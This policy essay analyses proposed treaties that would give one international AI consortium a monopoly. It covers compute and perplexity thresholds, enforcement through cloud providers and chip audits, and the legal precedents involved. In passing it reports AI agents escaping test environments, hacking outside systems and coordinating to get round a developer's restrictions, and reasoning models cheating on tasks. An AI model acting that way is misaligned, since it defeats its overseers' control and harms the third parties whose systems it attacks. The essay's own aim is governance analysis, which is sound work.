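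MAGIC's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is now three years old. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year since 2023, a company that obeyed the limit today could match a model that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP then, ten times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. If they have improved only threefold a year, it could still slightly exceed GPT-4. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this and wanted MAGIC to lower the limit over time. But at the sixfold rate, excluding the same capabilities today as in 2023 would require a limit of about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly twice the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in a week. A ban at that level would apply to many universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

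Lowering the threshold works for a few years before the reserved frontier starts to include ordinary computing. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a compute limit may eventually become unworkable for this reason.

### What Anthropic's models show

Much of the debate about thresholds has relied on outsiders' guesses, because companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

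All of those models fall below a 10²⁷ threshold by a factor of at least ten. If Forethought's treaty had been in force in 2026, Anthropic could have developed most of its products without the international project's permission. The treaty is meant to give the project a monopoly on AGI, so its supporters could reply that it doesn't matter if companies build today's models, which are not AGI. That reply works only if AGI will need a much larger training run than today's best models did, and Kaplan's figures make this less likely than it seemed.

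*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. It adds that, according to a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models may not include Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, which probably used more. Nesov also guesses that the large model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, just above Forethought's line.

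If Nesov is right, the line would still apply to the largest projects for a while, so a consortium founded now would have something to reserve. But the margin is small, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could train an equivalent of that model with less than 10²⁷ FLOP about three months later. The lines at 10²⁴ face a less immediate problem, because most of Anthropic's recent models probably exceed them, although Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit.

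### Ways around a limit on training

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger initial training run. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. Developers then use post-training methods, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks.

Post-training has at times mattered more than pretraining. OpenAI has published scores for how well its models predict text before post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. A limit that covered only pretraining would have allowed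 nearly all of that progress.

Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training, according to Scholefield and colleagues. MIRI's draft treaty includes it. *Article II* defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, so reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of data) both count, but writing better instructions for a finished model does not. This definition seems right, but it is hard to apply to models that already exist. A company could download an open-weight model and improve it. If officials count only the company's own training, the total may be small even though the resulting model is very capable. If they add the original developer's training, a student who slightly adjusts a large open model could break the law. The draft treats all further training of older models as post-training, which at least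 allows negotiators to set a separate limit for it.

Copying from a stronger model, known as distillation, is harder to count. A developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with far less computation. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate because the final training run no longer reflects all the computation behind them. They also warn that companies often do not disclose distillation, and that many recent models probably learned partly from text that other models wrote.

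A consortium that shared its best models widely would tend to weaken its own monopoly, even if nobody stole the weights. Forethought's project would sell API access to its models to countries in good standing, and the open letter for a "CERN for AI Safety" proposes something similar. Customers could collect the models' answers and use them to train a model of their own that stayed below the threshold. The consortium could limit this by restricting access or watching for suspicious use.

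The third way is to spend more computation when using a model. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or a thousand copies working together, can solve problems that a model answering quickly could not. Training thresholds don't cover this. MIRI's agreement would have inspectors check whether chips are running existing models, which it would allow, or training new ones. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when serving customers.

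Compute thresholds still have some use. Large developers still want large training runs, and a rule that counted all training, including the production of training data, would be much harder to avoid than one that counted only pretraining. But officials would need to know what a developer did at every stage, so the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

### Drawing the line by capability

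A more direct approach would be to reserve AI that can do certain dangerous things, as *A Narrow Path* does in part. This definition would not go out of date when algorithms improved, and it would not cover large but harmless models.

The main difficulty is that a company has to know whether a project is legal before it starts training, when there is no model to test yet. The campaign group PauseAI combines a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a rule about models that their developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but it concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. Tests during training would help, but a company could then start a run without knowing whether it would be allowed to finish.

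Regulators also need tests that people will accept as proof. Luca Righetti recommends starting from the evidence that would convince policymakers and working backwards. An example is a randomised trial in which untrained people try to make a biological weapon (presumably a harmless substitute in a real trial), some with a model's help and some without. This would be far better evidence than a biology quiz, but it would be slow and expensive, and a company could train another model before the results were in.

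A treaty could set a broader limit by reserving for the consortium any model above a certain overall capability score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one score. The best models have gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

One problem is that the leading models are very close together. In late 2025 the top ten scored within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress. If negotiators set the limit just above the best model's score, several companies would probably reach it within months of each other, and a small error in the score could determine which of them had broken the law.

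Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. This is less of a problem for a single legal limit, because officials only need to know which models are above it. An examiner can likewise set a pass mark without knowing how much harder each question is than the last. The objection is more serious for a plan to raise the limit in equal steps, because nobody would know how large a step was.

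Even the ranking of models depends on which tests are used. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at programming, and worse at identifying places from pictures, than their overall scores predicted. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A model with a modest overall score might be very good at designing viruses. An index is therefore a reasonable way to track general progress but a poor substitute for testing for specific dangers.

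### Perplexity

Another measure is how well a model predicts a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare their models this way, and Altman and Brockman then adopted the measure for their plan. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that AI's abilities come mainly from learning to make such predictions. Pachocki had in mind limits agreed among companies, but a treaty could also use the measure to define a reserved frontier.

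A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not seen, find the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" from models that score between about 0.68 and 0.7 on test text from OpenAI's own code.

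Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit does not have to be recalculated every year as algorithms improve, because a model trained with better algorithms reaches a lower score with the same computation. Developers also track this kind of score throughout pretraining and could stop a run when the score reached the limit. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure for limits of this kind.

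Kaplan agrees that the measure is an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, and so misses much of what makes models capable. It is easy to manipulate. It would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, since that would not affect their score. The last objection is more serious if, as MIRI reports, models trained to reason are especially prone to cheating on tasks.

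Manipulation would be easy partly because a developer under a limit benefits from a worse score. During pretraining, it could leave out the kind of text used in the test, then add it later. It could also change how its model divides words into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its score for the word is ln 4, or 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average score per token is 0.69. Their predictions are equally good, but the second appears far closer to the limit.

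Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this problem, but the choice of test text is harder to fix. All developers would need to use the same text, and it would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it or avoid it. An independent body could probably arrange this. OpenAI's test, however, uses private code that competitors cannot see, and Mowshowitz notes that the company admits the sample is small.

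It is also hard to know where to put the limit. As Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. And the scores have begun to change quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing Pachocki's window, which is 0.02 wide, would have taken eleven months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. That would give regulators very little time to study the first models in the window before deciding what to do next.

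Perplexity might work as one of several measures, as Pachocki proposes. By itself, it would be a worse basis for a monopoly than a compute threshold that included all stages of training, because a company could keep making its models much more capable without breaking the law.

### Limits on research and expert judgement

MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow the algorithmic progress that causes the problem, which would reduce g in the formula. If they lowered the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would still take 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, and a threshold might last for a decade instead of a few years.

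*Article VIII* of the draft treaty restricts research on better methods for frontier models, alternatives to machine learning, training with scattered or consumer hardware, making AI chips, and designing better ones. Members could not fund, teach or publish any research that the treaty's agency banned.

The categories are very broad. "Improvements" that make AI development more efficient could include a faster way to multiply tables of numbers, a problem mathematicians study for its own sake. The draft lets researchers ask the agency in advance whether their work is restricted, which would help, but many discoveries are accidental. Bans on publishing ideas are also legally difficult in some countries. The draft's annotations mention a 1979 American case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing what the magazine said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government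 dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates the right to free speech.

An exclusive consortium would have more trouble justifying limits on outside research than MIRI's agency would, because its own scientists would be doing the forbidden work. But it would also need those limits more, because its discoveries could leak. Forethought's project would presumably find many ways to train models more efficiently, and each one that leaked would reduce the computation an illegal developer needed. The project's treaty doesn't limit outside research, so the project would depend on secrecy or on frequently lowering the computation threshold.

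Some plans leave part of the question to experts. Under Forethought's treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when someone had built AGI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' convention would depend on similar judgements, because it sets its limits at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. A committee can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a private test result or a worrying discovery about how a model works. It is less suitable for defining a crime, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous current models are, and companies need to know in advance what is forbidden when the penalties include prison or closure. Committees would be more useful for deciding when to change a published limit than for deciding case by case who had crossed it.

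### Who may move the line

Somebody has to revise the measure, whichever one is used. The laws that Scholefield and colleagues describe give this power to a public authority that does not build AI. The European Union gives it to its AI Office, and the American executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed would have given it to a state agency. Miotti and Wasil's prohibition treaty would have its members review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that thresholds may need revision every couple of months.

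If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a threshold that members revise annually will be six times too high just before each revision. If they revise it every two months, it will never be more than about 35% too high. Few treaty organisations make decisions that often, so the members would probably have to delegate the revisions.

Forethought's proposed treaty leaves changes to the threshold "up to Intelsat for AGI", its name for the consortium. These changes are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could make them alone. It could raise the threshold to free an American company from supervision or lower it to bring a South Korean one under control. Lowering it could also affect non-members, because a country is in good standing only if it has not trained models above the threshold without permission. Removing that status would take a two-thirds vote, but a project that a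 government had already allowed could become grounds for cutting the country off from AI-related trade.

In Miotti and Wasil's version of MAGIC, the laboratory also sets the limit on its competitors. This conflict of interest is especially hard to detect because better algorithms give the laboratory a good reason to keep lowering the limit. A director who wanted to eliminate a competitor would ask for a lower limit and cite the same trend as one who wanted to protect the public. Since g could be anywhere from 1 to 50, either director could probably find an estimate to support the request.

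The founders could reduce this problem by having an independent body, rather than the laboratory, publish an estimate of g every few months. The threshold would fall by that amount unless the members voted otherwise. The laboratory would still have to supply data, since it would know the most about the latest methods. Any error in the estimate would compound over time. If the body assumed a threefold annual gain and the true figure was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

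Such a body could also watch for sudden changes in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their index would detect a doubling in that speed. It usually did within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate, not to move the line automatically.

### The missing evidence

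Better data could resolve much of the disagreement about compute thresholds. Kaplan's disclosure covers most of one company's models and gives only an upper limit. If every leading developer told a regulator how much compute it had used for pretraining, for post-training and for producing training data, officials could check which models each proposed threshold would have covered. They could then see whether dangerous abilities, such as the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos in April, first appeared above a given threshold.

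It is more important to measure how soon abilities first developed above the reserved frontier become available below it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, but their developers may be using similar amounts of computation, so this gap doesn't show how soon less computation would be enough. Researchers would need to find out how much computation a later developer needs to match a dangerous model, with and without training on its answers. They would also need to repeat the efficiency estimates with training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, where Ho and colleagues had too little data to tell whether progress is faster.

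If the compute needed to reach a given capability takes five years or more to fall a hundredfold, a consortium could define its frontier with a compute threshold and revise it at a manageable pace. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that drop would take a little over two and a half years, and the lowered threshold would soon cover thousands of ordinary projects. If distillation cuts the time to a few months, no limit on training would preserve the monopoly for long, and the founders would also have to restrict research and limit access to the consortium's own models.

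## Could national laws and regulators enforce the monopoly?

A treaty alone would not stop a company from developing banned AI, wherever the founders set the limit, because treaties bind states. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes implementing legislation. The MAGIC proposal does not include such legislation, so the best evidence on whether its ban could work comes from other plans, older laws on dangerous technologies and regulators' current powers.

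### From treaty to penalty

An implementing law would forbid anyone except the consortium from training models above the threshold, and would give a regulator the power to find and stop violations. *Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty describes how this would work for banned research. Each member would create or empower a domestic agency and amend its laws so that the agency could impose penalties heavy enough to deter violations. The agency would get to know researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what was off limits, and give them a secure way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident. Without that, a researcher who accidentally found a much more efficient training method would have good reason to hide it.

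Belfield describes how rules for training runs could grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government before a frontier run. Later they would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval, as rocket launches do. A monopoly that banned all other frontier runs would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the regulator would only have to find the runs. A licensing authority has to judge every safety case, which nobody yet knows how to do well. Forethought's narrower monopoly would lose this advantage, because someone would have to decide which large runs to allow.

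The regulator would need the power to halt a training run within hours, because punishing a developer after it has built something uncontrollable would be too late. Miotti and Wasil want developers to register large runs in a government database and officials to have a direct line to the companies' executives and researchers. This works for runs that companies declare, but to find undeclared runs, the regulator would depend on the businesses that supply computing power.

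### What cloud companies can see

MAGIC would rely on cloud companies to block illegal training runs, and Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring. A cloud company already tracks how many chips a customer rents and for how long in order to bill them, so it can estimate how much computation the customer could have done. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁴ operations, which is MAGIC's limit.

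The customer's bill does not show what the operations were for. The customer might have spent the month running a finished model for the public, which would be legal. A customer could also split a training run across three cloud companies, spending ten days with each and moving the partly trained weights from one to the next. Each company would see about a third of the limit.

To catch this, a regulator would have to collect reports from every cloud company and add them up for each customer. The companies would also have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, because a developer could rent under several names. None of this is especially difficult, but it is a new monitoring system, so the claim that countries would not need one is wrong even for rented computers.

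The monopoly would be harder to enforce against companies that own their data centres. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, where no outside supplier sees the work. Google, Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and develop AI, so they would have to report their own offences. Even an honest company may not know everything that happens on its computers. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had reached the internet and were coordinating to get round its restrictions. A company is unlikely to overlook a large training run of its own, but it might report one late or describe it as something else.

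Belfield describes a check that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, which relies less on the company's word. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. Suppose a company reports a group of chips as idle but is secretly using a tenth of them. Each puzzle has a 10% chance of reaching a busy chip, so 29 puzzles would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of exposing the company. If it were using only one chip in a hundred, the auditor would need about 300 puzzles for the same chance.

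The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but a company could hide an illegal run among chips that it truthfully reports as in use. Inspectors would still have to enter the building and compare the company's records with its machines. They would also need a complete list of the chips, which only the chipmakers and their distributors could supply.

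Chip suppliers would therefore need duties of their own. They could record every sale and resale, and stop supplying a company that refused inspection. Belfield would make access to the newest chips conditional on following the rules. A regulator could withdraw that access without waiting for a criminal trial, and losing it would hurt any developer that needed to keep up with its rivals. The penalty would not affect chips that a company already had.

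### The Atomic Energy Acts

The US government has held a legal monopoly on a technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of every plant that could produce it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb. Nobody could possess fissile material without the Commission's permission, and existing owners were entitled to compensation. Companies still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford as a contractor, much as an AI company might work for Forethought's project.

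Congress also allowed for a later international arrangement on atomic energy. If the United States joined one, any part of the Act that conflicted with it would have no effect while the conflict lasted. A national AI ban could contain the same clause, which would suit the order Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind, with national bans first and the consortium afterward.

The monopoly lasted eight years in its original form. By 1954 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and the government wanted to share civilian technology with its allies before the Soviet Union did. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies build and run reactors under licence. They could also hold fissile material, but the government owned it until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Nuclear weapons stayed closed to private business.

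The 1946 Act shows that Congress can create such a monopoly, but conditions were much easier then. The government had paid for almost the whole atomic industry during the war, so hardly any company lost a business. The commercial use that undid the monopoly was still years away, whereas frontier AI is already in commercial use. The Act also reserved for the government a rare metal that inspectors could weigh. Model weights can be copied in minutes, so the closest equivalent in AI is a stock of advanced chips, but those have many lawful uses, unlike plutonium.

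### Chemical weapons and *Bond v. United States*

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates an industry that stayed private. It requires each member to make the banned acts crimes under its own law and to appoint a national authority, which deals with the international inspectorate in The Hague. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, while the Commerce Department collects declarations from chemical companies and accompanies the inspectors on visits. A country may make limited amounts of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research and protection, but this production is mostly reserved for a single approved facility.

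Implementation was slow and incomplete. Congress passed the American law in October 1998, eighteen months after the convention took effect. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. An AI treaty could easily have the same problems. A government might let inspectors into its companies' data centres but not into those its armed forces use, which would leave some of the most worrying projects uninspected.

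Courts can also narrow an implementing law. After Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had gotten a close friend of hers pregnant, she repeatedly spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under one such law with using a chemical weapon. The law seemed to cover the case, since it applied to any chemical that could harm people unless its owner had a peaceful purpose. But in 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly shown that it intended to turn a local assault into a federal weapons crime.

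*Bond* would be little help to a large AI company, because Congress would clearly have meant the law to cover its training runs and can regulate a national industry without relying on a treaty. The decision matters more in marginal cases, such as a student who slightly adjusts a large open-weight model and so technically exceeds a limit on total training. It also shows a risk of definitions that depend on purpose, such as Forethought's. The chemical weapons law was so broad because almost any substance can be used as a weapon, and the Court responded by looking for limits that Congress had not written. A numerical threshold leaves a court less to interpret, provided that Congress states plainly whom it covers.

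### What present law could do

No major government now has a law that could support a monopoly. In the United States, companies may voluntarily give the government access to frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release under Executive Order 14409, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would make that access compulsory. It would not require government approval for a release, and the National Security Agency could only offer guidance on threats it found. Neither measure would let officials stop a training run.

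The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly regulates products. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, as well as models that exist only for scientific research. Its preamble suggests that it also excludes some models that companies use only internally.

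The Commission may hear about a model before its training ends, because a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Commission cannot forbid the training run on the ground that someone else has the exclusive right to carry it out.

The exemption became controversial in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. One reasonable reply is that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents hacked real systems. But the Act defines such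 tests as deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape may not count. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations as early as that month.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, it will have power only over dangerous testing, which is much less than the power to reserve development for a single body. A monopoly would need a new European law that applied to the training run itself. One precedent is the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community. The treaty made Euratom the owner of special fissile materials in civilian use but left companies free to use what they lawfully held.

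### The Sanders bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), an AI would count as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power.

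The sponsors narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The version they introduced requires a system to exceed human performance, so an AGI that only equalled people might escape the permanent ban. Either wording would be hard to apply in a criminal trial. A defendant could dispute which tasks count and which humans are the standard for comparison, and American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws so vague that people cannot tell what they forbid.

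The bill's second tier has a clearer boundary, covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The bill would immediately pause work on these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. An administration that disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

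Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much milder rule. Today's models sometimes deceive their users, so a strict ban might apply to products already on sale.

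Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison in some cases, and the sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty." The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

The bill's international provisions are aimed at a wider ban and do not mention a joint developer. The department would work with the State Department on agreements to prohibit superintelligence, and American policy would include export controls and coordination with allies. The pause would not depend on any of these measures being in place. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a domestic pause before other countries agree.

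The bill is therefore closer to MIRI's ban than to MAGIC, though it would license AI in the tier below superintelligence. It forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, which presumably includes an international laboratory on American soil. But it would establish much of what an exclusive consortium needs, including a regulator with power over development, a compute threshold and prison sentences. Congress could adapt it to create a monopoly by giving the consortium the only charter above some limit. If the consortium was meant to build superintelligence, Congress would also have to write an exception to the permanent ban.

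### Constitutional objections

American companies would almost certainly challenge a monopoly in court, partly on free speech grounds. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, as in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but they have also let governments regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. A compute threshold would probably survive because it applies regardless of a model's output. Limits on publishing research would be much more vulnerable. The government dropped its 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the courts settled whether such limits are constitutional.

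Compensating AI companies for lost property could be a larger expense. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a ban on a harmful activity does not usually count as a taking. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas did not have to compensate brewers when it outlawed beer. For less drastic regulation, courts weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. The companies' ability to keep selling their existing models and use their chips for permitted work weakens their claim to compensation.

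The consortium strengthens that claim, because a government that bans a business as dangerous but lets its own contractor carry it on looks more like it is taking the business without paying for it. If the government also ordered companies to hand over their model weights, it would very probably owe compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Given what the leading companies are worth, the cost could be enormous. Hiring the companies, as Forethought suggests, would avoid much of this dispute, but only for those that got the contract.

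Inspection is a smaller obstacle. Under the American law on chemical weapons, officials need a warrant if a company refuses them entry, and the same rule could work for data centres. *Article IX* also suggests that inspectors might monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a suspect's past phone locations, so continuous tracking of scientists who are not suspected of a crime would be hard to defend.

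A new threshold set by the consortium might have no effect in the United States until an American agency adopted it. In 2006, a federal appeals court considered a decision by the members of the Montreal Protocol, MAGIC's main precedent, about how much of an ozone-damaging pesticide countries could still use. The court refused to treat the decision as binding American law, partly because Congress might not be allowed to hand its lawmaking power to an international body. If each change to the threshold took a year of consultation and lawsuits, algorithms could improve several times over before it took effect.

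### Dividing the work

These legal limits are a reason to leave coercive powers with national governments. Miotti and Wasil would do this for their middle tier, but MAGIC, itself a developer, would certify the regulators, which would give it influence over the officials who police everyone else. An independent inspectorate would be better placed to certify them, and could protect companies' secrets from MAGIC, which competes with them.

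| Task | Best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing models above the line | Consortium | It alone has the exemption |
| Recommending a new threshold | Independent international body | The consortium gains from a lower one |
| Making the threshold binding | National regulator | Domestic courts may ignore an international decision |
| Collecting reports from cloud and chip companies | National regulator | It can compel them to answer |
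| Inspecting data centres | National officials with international inspectors | Officials can get warrants, and inspectors reassure other members |
| Stopping runs and prosecuting offenders | National regulator and courts | No international body has police |
| Checking that each country enforces the ban | Independent international body | Governments may protect their own companies |

The national regulator could adopt new thresholds quickly if the implementing law let it do so by a short, fixed procedure. It would have less control over the consortium's own laboratories, which might be immune from national law.

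### Countries that stay out

A treaty creates no duties for countries that do not join, and a company might move to one of them. Members could still prosecute some of the people involved. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to apply their criminal law to their own citizens abroad, and an AI treaty could do the same. An American engineer who joined a forbidden project overseas would then risk arrest on returning home. Members could also forbid their cloud companies to serve such projects from any country, since a law that covered only chip shipments would miss customers who used the chips over the internet.

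The scarcity of experts may make the monopoly easier to enforce for a while. An annotation to MIRI's draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A consortium could hire many of them to continue their old work, which a ban with no exempt developer could not offer. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center similarly paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would be less tempted to work for other governments. The scarcity of AI experts will matter less, however, as AI does more of the research.

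Trade restrictions would put pressure on the countries themselves. The Montreal Protocol made members stop trading CFCs with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. For AI, the chip export controls that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would be the equivalent. A separate Sanders bill from March 2026 would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections, including China, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*.

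Export controls are more likely to come in time if the threshold is high. A non-member that already had 10,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of their top speed would reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so cutting off new chips would not prevent a violation. Reaching Forethought's 10²⁷ at the same rate would take almost eight years, so export controls would be a serious obstacle, at least until better algorithms reduced the computation needed. They would work best against countries that cannot make advanced chips. China already makes its own, less advanced AI chips, so a monopoly that left China out would probably have a competitor that no member's regulator could inspect.

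## Which law would bind the international developer itself?

National regulators could prosecute a company that exceeded the limit, but the one laboratory allowed to exceed it might be immune from national courts and officials. Its founders would have to decide which safety rules it must follow, who could stop it, and who would pay if one of its models harmed people. Hausenloy and colleagues do not name a court for MAGIC, and Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on immunity, liability or courts.

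### How an organisation becomes a legal person

A consortium needs legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights, make contracts, own property and be a party to claims. Without it, the member governments would have to act together each time the project bought chips or sued over a theft. Modern treaties usually grant it expressly, as the founding treaty of ITER does. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom are building in southern France. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (IAEA, 2007) allows ITER to make agreements with countries. It also allows ITER to sign contracts, own property, obtain licences and go to court in every member's territory.

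The United Nations Charter left the question open. After assassins in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a responsible state. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court advised that it could. The judges reasoned that the UN's members had given it tasks it could not perform if 58 or more foreign ministries had to join in every claim, so they must have meant it to bring claims alone. The court agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could claim for the victims' losses.

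On this reasoning, an organisation has only the rights and duties that its purposes require, but some of them may be implied. If a treaty gave a consortium the purpose of preventing dangerous AI, its lawyers might argue that it had an implied power to inspect or punish other developers. The founders would be wise to list the powers the consortium does not have.

The opinion also covered countries outside the UN. Under it, fifty states, "the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create an organisation whose legal existence non-members had to accept. The same might apply to MAGIC if nearly every country joined. Forethought's nine founders could not rely on this argument, so China, for example, might refuse to deal with their project as a legal person and instead address its complaints to the nine governments. This would probably matter only in a serious dispute,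 because countries routinely deal with small organisations they have not joined.

### What immunity does to people with a claim

Immunity protects an organisation from interference by a single government. Without it, a court in the host state could order MAGIC to hand over its model weights as evidence. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this purpose but also considered what the two men who brought the case had lost because of it.

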